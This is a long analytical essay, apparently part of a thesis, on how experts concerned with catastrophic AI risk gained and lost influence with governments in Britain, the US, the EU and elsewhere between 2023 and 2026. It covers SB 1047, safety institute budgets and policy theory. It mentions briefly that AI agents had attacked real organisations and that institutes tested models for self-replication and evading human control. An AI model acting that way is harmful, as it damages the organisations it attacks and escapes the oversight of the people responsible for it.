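1. New governments replaced the politicians who had listened. Access should have dropped in London after July 2024 and in Washington after 20 January 2025, and held where the same people stayed in office.
2. Competition with China made caution look expensive, above all after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. London and Brussels should have reacted as well as Washington.
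3. Companies lobbied against regulation. Experts should have lost most wherever a binding rule was close.
4. Politicians turned against the experts' movement after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill, in 2024. Access should have started to fall in 2024, and in America first.
5. No disaster happened. Interest should have faded slowly everywhere.
6. Politicians stopped admitting that they didn't understand AI, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues. Demand for expert briefings should have fallen most where politicians had already had plenty of them.

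### New governments

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Trump's revocation of Biden's order to argue that safety policies seldom survive elections, because new leaders put competitiveness first. The speed of the revocation supports this, as does a comment in the online discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance. The commenter had talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 and said that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, but that their party disliked regulation and wanted to reject whatever Biden had done.

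But the change had begun before Trump took office. France's AI commission dismissed fears of extinction in March 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) points out that the Seoul summit added innovation to the agenda that May. In September, California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

A change of governing party doesn't explain the British case well, because Peter Kyle became less demanding once he was responsible for economic growth. As Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, he responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on AI companies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Fifteen months later, as technology secretary, he renamed AISI and had not produced a bill.

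### China and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained its models for a fraction of what American companies spent. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) describes how rival Chinese systems cast doubt on the assumptions behind American investment and foreign policy. If China was only months behind, a rule that delayed American models by a few months could let it catch up.

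DeepSeek's R1 model came out too late to explain the revocation of Biden's AI executive order, which Trump's party had promised in July 2024. Its release may have made Vance's speech in Paris three weeks later more pointed, but the argument it strengthened, about the threat from Chinese AI, was older. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in *The Atlantic*, recalls that AI executives had shifted from warning about rogue AI to calling Chinese AI the greater threat.

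Competition with China had earlier helped some experts, such as Buchanan, who worked on the 2022 chip restrictions. This rivalry can make the US government more willing to restrict what China buys but less willing to restrict what American companies build.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes early 2025 as the start of an international investment race. OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data centre project, and the Bank of China had announced $137 billion for AI infrastructure. European governments reacted. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen announced a €58 billion programme and declared that "the AI race is far from over". The Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive the same week.

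Yet the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models and published its code of practice before those duties took effect, and AISI kept testing for loss of control. Fear of falling behind changed budgets and speeches in all these places but had much less effect on rules already in force.

### Lobbying and the veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have been the first American law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would have covered models that took at least $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, as well as versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. The main duties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill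 opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), were that developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after winning amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

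In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence.

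Newsom's first objection is a better argument for a wider bill than for no bill, and a wider bill would have angered more companies. He began his letter by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The letter can't show how much their lobbying influenced him, but the outcome is what the lobbying explanation predicts.

The timing of company lobbying does not fit the fall in access well. OpenAI was already lobbying the EU in September 2022, so companies were pressing governments throughout the period when experts were gaining access. In 2025 technology groups even lobbied to save the US AI Safety Institute. Companies fought hardest against liability and licences, and tolerated experts who only tested models or wrote voluntary standards. Lobbying therefore explains why so little of the experts' advice became binding much better than it explains who had a job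 in government.

### OpenAI's board and the backlash

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, by which time Toner and McCauley were due to leave the board.

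After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, many people in Silicon Valley concluded that believers in AI doom had nearly destroyed a successful company. There is little evidence that such beliefs motivated the board. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety.

Governments kept listening to the experts after the OpenAI board crisis. EU negotiators agreed on duties for frontier models sixteen days after Altman's return, and the US AI Safety Institute hired Christiano the following April despite reported protests by NIST staff. SB 1047 probably did more damage to the experts' access, because it forced well-known experts to take sides publicly on a bill that many investors hated.

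The most powerful spokesman for the backlash was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion on propaganda. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt says much of their money came from a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, and calls the movement top-down.

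Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum saw those risks too. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks claimed. He added that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

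Adelstein's second point is strong. Sacks's main evidence was a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same survey found similar figures to the American one in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where American advocacy groups spend far less. Weiss-Blatt's argument about the money is better supported, since a few donors did pay for much of the network. Adelstein is right that a worry isn't false just because rich people share it, but that doesn't answer the complaint that officials heard too few other voices.

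Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that Sacks targeted AI safety advocates because he could attack them without starting a fight inside the Republican Party. No Republican senator was an effective altruist, whereas powerful Republicans care about jobs and children's mental health and would have objected if he had dismissed those worries.

Sacks launched the "doomer" campaign nine months after most of the experts had left the executive branch, so it can't have caused their departure, though it may have discouraged officials from inviting them back. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) shows him making a similar case in January 2026. He gave up his White House post that March to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

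His departure didn't restore the experts' access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June the commerce and treasury secretaries had taken the lead. Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing regime, and the national cyber director's head of policy was preparing to leave, which would further reduce technical expertise. An administration could evidently become stricter with AI companies without consulting the experts who had long called for tighter controls.

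### No disaster, and no more first impressions

*The Atlantic*'s article suggests that doomsday predictions became less convincing once the shock of ChatGPT wore off. In 2024 chatbots were still telling people to put glue on pizza. But there had been no AI disaster in 2023 either, when the experts' access was growing fastest, so the lack of one can't fully explain why access later narrowed. The difference was that politicians had by then heard the warnings and lived through a year or two without a disaster. This should have weakened the experts as much in Brussels as in Washington, but they lost less influence in Brussels.

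Leicht's explanation concerns what politicians think they know. His argument, which he published after the Paris summit, runs as follows:

1. Safety advocates succeeded in 2023 by shaping politicians' first encounters with AI. Sunak is his main example.
2. This worked because politicians knew they were ignorant and good explanations were scarce. Experts could attach their policy advice to information that politicians urgently wanted.
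3. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, and believed they knew more than they did, so they no longer wanted the information.
4. The experts had also stopped looking neutral. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.
5. Advocates therefore needed political leverage, and they had none. Voters tell pollsters they favour safety rules but rank other issues far higher. Neither party had adopted the cause. The policies were also too costly, politically and economically, to pass quietly with support from both parties.
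6. A disaster might not come to the rescue, because AI could go well until it goes catastrophically wrong.

He concluded that renaming safety "security" would fail unless advocates also gave up some of their demands. He also advised against seeking quick wins, such as through another state legislative fight like the one over SB 1047, because they would make enemies without affecting how companies build the most powerful systems.

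The first two premises fit Sunak's conduct in 2023 well. The third is very hard to test because nobody measured how confident politicians were. It also doesn't account for turnover, since each election brings in ministers who have never had a serious briefing on AI. Burnham became alarmed within months of taking office in 2026.

Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, expected that kind of change. In November 2025 Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, listed changes of government, other priorities and a sense of competition as possible reasons for the loss of interest, and treated ups and downs as inevitable. She recommended three things at once:

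- make better arguments for safety, to officials and to the public;
- take politicians' interest as fixed, and propose policies that reduce AI risk while truly serving their other goals, such as government testing, preparation for cyber-attacks or vaccine research;
- draft rules that can't pass yet, so that they are ready if an incident or a startling new model changes the mood.

Leicht and Whittlestone both reject presenting an old agenda in new words. Leicht thought the conditions of 2023 had gone for good and that waiting for a wake-up call was a poor plan, while Whittlestone wanted advocates to prepare for one. Official interest returned in 2026, which supports Whittlestone on that point, but Leicht was probably right that politicians would no longer treat the experts as neutral guides.

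### Did influence fall or move?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academic leaders how California should govern frontier AI. Li had opposed the bill, but the inquiry did not exclude people who had supported it. Bengio, Toner and Anderljung reviewed the draft, as did the sceptic Narayanan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took its account of the risks directly from Bengio's international report. It found that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft, and cited AI companies' own test results. It endorsed no bill, but favoured published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

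Wiener began 2025 with a modest new bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto of Wiener's earlier bill. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law responsive to the report's recommendations. Newsom had reason to credit a report he commissioned, but the order of events supports the claim.

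New York and Illinois followed. The table compares their laws with the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | California, September 2025 | New York, December 2025 | Illinois, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Submitted to the attorney general | Published | Published, in more detail | Published |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
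| Outside audit | Every year | None | One, when a company first qualifies | Every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York's legislature had passed a stronger version, which would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing it with California's text, almost word for word. Legislators won back the shorter deadline and a new state office to oversee AI, but lost the ban on unsafe releases and a threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered developers with little revenue. Hochul signed the bill a week after Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

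Illinois's AI regulation bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI among those who helped shape the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, an industry association, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Wisor himself noted the bill's main weakness, which is that auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a company could do that and still release something dangerous.

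The vote counts against Leicht's view that AI safety had become too partisan to win broad support. It is consistent with his view that such support depends on policies that impose little burden, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but could accept this bill. His warning that state laws would matter little looks too pessimistic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard, since developers operate in all of them.

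Some influence therefore moved from Washington to the states, though the experts were already working there in February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047 and the White House was still sympathetic to them. Their methods changed too. Leicht's *The Flood* describes rival political funds, one backing safety rules and one opposing them, that fought in 2026 over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law. He lost, after spending that Leicht puts at $19 million. Safety groups also campaigned against a draft federal bill that would have adopted the strongest state rules on frontier AI nationally, because it would have overridden many other state laws. Lobbyists with allies in trade unions and child safety groups have to make such choices, which advisers to a minister seldom face.

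*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further, arguing that fear of losing control of AI grew from a fringe concern into a mainstream political priority in under three years. Its main evidence is the orders, summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024, which can't show what happened to the experts afterwards. The state laws are better evidence that the experts' influence survived, though in a weaker form than they had wanted.

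The election is the best explanation for why Washington changed so abruptly, though lobbying better explains which duties lawmakers cut from the laws. The other causes mostly made it easier for politicians to do what they already wanted to do.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Governments it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day | The mood had shifted by mid-2024; Labour had promised more than Sunak and delivered no bill | United States |
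| Competition with China | Investment race of early 2025; Vance's speech | The EU kept its rules and AISI its tests; rivalry had earlier helped some experts | United States and France; Britain and the EU in spending more than in rules |
| Industry lobbying | SB 1047 vetoed; New York's bill weakened | Companies lobbied while access was growing, and defended the US institute | California, New York, France; the EU in part |
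| Backlash against the movement | Sacks's campaign; experts' known positions on SB 1047 | The EU agreed its rules and the US hired Christiano after the OpenAI crisis | United States from 2025 |
| No disaster | Warnings lost force during 2024 | There was no disaster in 2023 either; the EU's rules survived | None by itself |
| End of admitted ignorance | Sunak wanted briefings in 2023; later politicians had firmer views | Nobody measured it; new leaders such as Burnham still listened | United States, perhaps |

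## What budgets, staff and mandates show about influence

Most of the institutes built around the catastrophic-risk experts' methods gained money or staff after early 2025, or were promised more. This suggests that governments had not simply stopped listening to those experts. It doesn't show that the experts became more influential, because governments fund institutes for many reasons.

### What each figure can show

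Governments announce spending they want people to notice, and they may announce the same sum twice. A sum may also cover several years. In November 2024, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) gave the institute's budget as C$50 million over five years. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) lists C$50 million for the same institute in a new national strategy. This could be new funding or the earlier C$50 million announced again.

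Actual spending would be better evidence than budgets, but it is much harder to find. Budgets also leave out what an institute gets for free. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing, many times its own budget.

Staff numbers are a better guide than budgets to whether a government can check what companies tell it. But governments count staff differently, and some include people who work mainly elsewhere. Legal powers are politically harder for a government to adopt than funding or staff increases, because companies object to them. However, a government can hold these powers for years without using them.

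None of these figures shows why a government acted. An institute could grow because experts persuaded ministers, because a rival country had a larger one, or because an AI model had recently broken into a computer network.

### Money, staff and powers from 2023 to 2026

The first table lists funding by the year governments announced or allocated it. It omits actual spending because the official documents cited here don't include those figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

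| Institute | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100m, before the turn to safety | — | £66m for 2025/26, then £240m over four years | £120m more |
| United States | — | $10m | — | $11m, with $28m requested for 2027 |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | Not founded | — | — | — |
| Canada | Not founded | C$50m over five years | — | C$50m, perhaps the same money |
| Japan | Not founded | ¥380m | ¥8.8bn | — |
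| South Korea | Not founded | — | — | A sharp increase, sum unknown |
| Singapore | Not founded | — | — | — |
| France | Not founded | Not founded | — | — |

The second table gives staff numbers from 2024 and legal powers.

| Institute | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2025 | Staff in 2026 | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | — | About 200, including 90 specialists | More than 100 technical staff | None |
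| United States | About 30 | — | — | None |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | — | — | More than 40, most of them technical | The office can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Canada | — | — | — | None; it offers research and guidance |
| Japan | — | About 30 | 31, including shared staff | None |
| South Korea | 8 | 18 planned | — | None, though a law recognises the institute |
| Singapore | — | — | — | — |
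| France | Not founded | Staff from existing agencies | — | None of its own |

Many of the gaps come from how governments set up these bodies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a small policy office that pays two other organisations to run the research, so a headcount would miss most of the people doing the work. Slides from Japan's AI Safety Institute on its foreign counterparts place Singapore's institute inside an existing university centre. South Korea's institute began with eight people on loan from a state research institute, with plans to reach about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

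In May 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people (the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*). In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted about 125 and found that the safety unit still had no head. By August 2026 the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). That would bring the two units to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

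American budget figures need careful reading because people sometimes quote a ceiling set by Congress as a grant. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement for the 2026 budget set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. House members, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), described the same money as $10 million "allocated" to the centre. NIST's budget office puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $11 million.

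Comparing countries' budgets can be badly misleading. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Office to strengthen the country's institute, compared Britain's initial £100 million with ¥380 million from a single Japanese supplementary budget. At the office's exchange rate of ¥200 to the pound, the British sum is more than 50 times larger. But the £100 million was start-up money for an unstated period, and Japan had since given its institute ¥8.8 billion in another supplementary budget. The British institute's £66 million for one year is only 1.5 times that. The second comparison is fairer, though Japan's money may also have to last longer than a year.

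### The British money, step by step

Ministers announced £100 million for Britain's AI taskforce in April 2023, before the government turned to AI safety. Experts on catastrophic risk therefore can't take credit for the amount, although it is the sum people most often associate with that turn. They may have influenced how the taskforce used the money. If so, they redirected funds in 2023 but may not have added any.

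The 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for several years, is a better test. By then Labour was in power and had renamed AISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for its AI action plan:

£240 million ÷ £2,000 million = 12%

To find the annual amount, one has to know how many years the money covers. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets for three years from 2026/27 but capital budgets for four. The two periods give different answers:

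- over three years, £240 million ÷ 3 = £80 million a year;
- over four years, £240 million ÷ 4 = £60 million a year.

The technology department allocated AISI a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). That was a 21% increase on the first reading and a 9% cut on the second. A later table from the department (DSIT, 2025) settles the question, giving AISI £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30 "to maintain current operations".

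The cut is larger after inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, 16% less than AISI had that year. British payments to EU programmes were the only other item in the same table that fell between 2025/26 and 2026/27. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research, was due to more than double by 2029/30.

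These figures were plans, and the department warned that they might not match final spending. AISI's website still gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. In October 2026, the government gave AISI another £120 million. If that covers the three and a half years left in the period, it adds about £34 million a year and raises the annual total by more than half. So the experts' best year for funding since 2023 came after AI agents had attacked real organisations, and the attacks may explain the increase better than anything the experts said.

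AISI's £240 million is 12% of the action plan's funding, but about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for those years. The 12% figure is more useful for judging influence, because ministers drew up the action plan to promote growth and could have left AISI out of it.

It is harder to guess what AISI would have received without the catastrophic-risk experts, since the security agencies would probably have wanted some testing anyway. The safest conclusion is that a new government, under pressure to find money for growth, kept about nine-tenths of the funding for an institute it had inherited. Haas would have expected this once experts had obtained posts and budgets.

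### Safety beside promotion

Governments spent far more on promoting AI than on their safety institutes. Britain planned to invest over £2 billion in AI, including about £1 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*.

| Country | Safety institute | AI promotion | Promotion per unit of safety money |
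|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240m over four years | £1.76bn, the rest of the action plan's money | About 7 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$925.6m over five years for public AI infrastructure | About 19 |
| Japan | ¥8.8bn | More than ¥1tn, period not fixed | More than 110 |
| South Korea | — | 9.9tn won in 2026 | — |

The Canadian infrastructure figure is from *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (Lewis, 2025). The Korean figure is from *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (MLex, 2025), which describes it as nearly triple the previous year's.

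These ratios exaggerate how little governments cared about safety, because promoting AI involves buying chips and buildings, while a testing institute mostly needs salaries and can borrow the chips. The two kinds of spending also overlap. When AISI opened a £5 million research fund in March 2025, the government said in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that the work would raise public confidence and so increase adoption and growth. The fund would also pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control, so a minister who wanted only growth and a researcher who feared catastrophe could both have approved it.

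### More money for a narrower job

CAISI shows how a body's budget and mandate can move in opposite directions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, sets out the administration's request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would have cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that reduction was in local projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's budget would have fallen by 28% even excluding them.

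The extra money was for speeding up American innovation, achieving "dominance over foreign competitors", studying Chinese models, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. In March, NIST (2026) had listed the centre's five focus areas, which covered adoption, foreign markets, competition with China and security, but did not include loss of control.

The administration asked for two and a half times as much money for CAISI, but ten days after the budget presentation, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) also noted that Trump's new executive order gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

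Covering a shorter list of risks can cost more, because testing a model's hacking skills takes expensive specialists and computing power. Officials who want money describe their work in terms the president already favours. Governments also find it easier to give an institute money than power, because only power obliges companies to do anything.

South Korea followed a similar course. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reports that the head of the country's AI safety institute expected sharply higher funding in 2026 and said the leading institutes were turning from hypothetical threats to malicious uses of AI. According to the OECD, a law that took effect in January 2026 gave his institute a legal basis, but he had insisted when the institute launched that it was not a regulator.

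Japan's government wanted its institute to help make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Even so, the catastrophic-risk experts may have influenced the institute's budget indirectly, through the example of Britain's AISI. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling party urged the government to use Britain's AISI as its benchmark, and Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". Japan would probably have set a lower target, or none, if Britain's AISI hadn't existed.

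### Where senior staff came from and went

AISI's scientific leaders came largely from AI companies and universities. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The first director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office, but Adam Beaumont, who later ran the institute as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Researchers therefore kept control of much of the science, while the top job went to someone from intelligence, a background that fits the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, better than its publications do.

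Some of AISI's people took their experience to Brussels. Rajkumar and Zacherl helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and Transformer reports that Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the AI Office's safety unit from AISI. The unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and another recruit came from Google. These moves are better evidence of influence than a budget because they show how one government's methods could reach another, but they don't show whether the new employer followed the recruits' advice.

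In Washington, someone could lose a job for having worked at an AI company. In April 2026 the government dropped CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction while he was still completing the formalities (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. If the second account is right, CAISI could not protect the expert it had found from a political veto.

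Elsewhere, the leaders of safety institutes came from fields other than catastrophic risk, so the spread of institutes does not mean that catastrophic-risk experts were running them. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's institute, was still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo in July 2026 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). South Korea's director is a specialist in security and digital ethics (Korea AI Safety Institute, *AISI Leadership*).

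### A simple score, and how it misleads

These institutes could be ranked by giving them one point each for a growing budget, at least 30 staff, legal powers, and having "safety" in their name, which is a rough sign of their mandate. The scores below are for early September 2026, before Britain's extra £120 million.

| Institute | Growing budget | At least 30 staff | Legal powers | "Safety" in the name | Score |
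|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| CAISI | Yes | Yes, in 2024 | No | No | 2 |
| Japan's institute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 or 4 |

The ranking puts Japan's institute well above AISI, which Japan was trying to copy. Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged that its institute, unlike AISI, lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and had mostly produced guides for companies. One tool the institute published under its own name came from contractors, including the electronics company NEC. The institute also did not check models for hidden backdoors.

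AISI loses a point because Kyle changed its name, although it went on to fund 60 alignment projects. Scoring whether the institute studies loss of control, instead of what it is called, would correct that. The score would still reward Japan for funding that had not yet produced any tests at its institute. It would also give an institute the same one point for legal powers as for having 30 staff, although an office that can fine OpenAI is in a different position from one that writes guides.

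The score's main problem is that it measures what an institute has, not what its government did because of the institute, and more categories wouldn't solve that. The figures are more useful for following one institute over time, alongside the reasons its government gave for each change. Even then, a budget commitment may not last as long as it appears to. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the department that had promised AISI its £240 million. Computer Weekly reports that Lord Tarassenko asked for assurances that the institute would maintain its momentum. He said that reorganising a ministry takes about a year, during which AI companies produce three generations of models.

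## Does crisis bring experts influence? The theory tested

Budgets and staff lists show where experts had settled by 2026, but they can't show whether the shock of ChatGPT put them there. Haas's theory says that shocks do this, in four steps:

1. A shock makes leaders uncertain about what is happening and what their choices would lead to.
2. Uncertain leaders seek advice from experts.
3. The experts' beliefs about causes shape policy.
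4. Influence lasts where experts hold posts in the bureaucracy.

A whole sequence of steps like this is less likely to occur than any single step in it. If each step followed from the one before in 80% of cases, a shock would bring lasting influence in only about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). One country where experts gained nothing therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it can show which step failed.

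### The four steps in five governments

| Government | 1. Uncertainty | 2. Advice sought | 3. Beliefs shaped policy | 4. Influence lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes, from catastrophic-risk experts and company heads | Yes for tests, no for law | Yes, through AISI |
| United States | Yes | Yes, though some experts already had access | Yes for tests and reporting | Methods lasted, the reporting duty did not |
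| European Union | Yes, but governments were already writing rules | Yes, mainly for the code of practice | Yes, in what companies must test | Yes, so far |
| China | Hard to tell | Advisers were already in post | In voluntary guidance | Little of it was ever binding |
| France | Yes | Yes, mainly from economists and industry | No | Rival experts got the lasting posts |

The first step of Haas's theory held nearly everywhere, but leaders asked different questions. Sunak asked about danger, while Borne asked about competing. The theory doesn't predict which question leaders will ask after a shock, and that question largely determined whom each government called.

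Governments sought advice after ChatGPT's release, but in Washington and Beijing the shock mostly widened access that experts already had. France fits the theory less well, because it consulted widely but appointed no one known mainly for work on catastrophic risk to its commission.

The evidence on the third step is good but narrow. Governments adopted tests for self-replication, a definition that mentions evading human control, and a compulsory list of risks. The experts also believed that competition would push companies to release dangerous models unless somebody could stop them. Most governments accepted that models might be dangerous but did little about the competition. Only the EU gave a regulator the power to take a frontier model off the market.

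The theory's fourth step fit the evidence best. AISI kept working on loss of control, and the EU kept its rules on it, while politicians preferred to talk about growth. CAISI, however, kept its methods but stopped publishing its findings, so the experts' posts protected their methods better than their control over the results.

### Which conditions varied

All five governments faced the same shock within the same few months, so the shock can't explain why they responded differently. Nor can Cross's first condition, a new and uncertain issue, because it was much the same in every capital. Her other conditions did vary:

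- **Rivals.** France had a cohesive group of rival experts with a Turing Award winner among them. Britain had critics of the taskforce, but they mostly wanted more attention to present harms, not faster development.
- **Stage of policy.** The EU had a law under negotiation and needed people to fill in technical details. Britain had no bill to work on.
- **Fit with existing institutions.** Testing for weapons and hacking suited GCHQ and NIST. It did little for ministries that wanted investment.
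- **Reach.** A British prime minister with a majority can usually get a law passed, so persuading one person may be enough. An American president can't create a licensing system without Congress.

Britain and France make the most useful pair, because they have similar populations and economies and both wanted to lead in AI. But France had LeCun and Aghion, and it also had Mistral, a domestic company that binding rules could hurt. Britain's leading laboratory belonged to Google, and the laboratory's head had signed the extinction statement. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of French ministers' respect for their economists from the effect of their hopes for Mistral. Five governments are too few to separate the effects of at least four varying conditions.

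*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis on the American and Chinese AI safety movements between 2015 and 2024, argues that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition kept it from lasting influence in either country. Cross's list of conditions does not include such competition. It explains well why neither government would hold back its own companies, but less well why the United States changed course so sharply within a few months in 2025 and again in 2026, when China was a rival throughout.

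### A forecast made in 2020

Haydn Belfield scored the AI community on Cross's conditions in *Activism by the AI Community*, a paper presented in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT. He also predicted how each condition would change over the next few years, which was riskier than fitting the conditions to events whose outcome was already known.

| Condition | Belfield's forecast | What happened |
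|---|---|---|
| New, prominent issue | Novelty fades, but the issue stays complex and prominent | Prominence jumped in 2023 and again in 2026 |
| Access to decision-makers | High-level access continues | It grew in 2023 and fell in Washington in 2025 |
| Respected data | Data improve | Institutes began publishing tests of models |
| Early or technical stage | Terms of debate harden, but jumps in capability may pose new problems | ChatGPT and Claude Mythos both reopened the debate |
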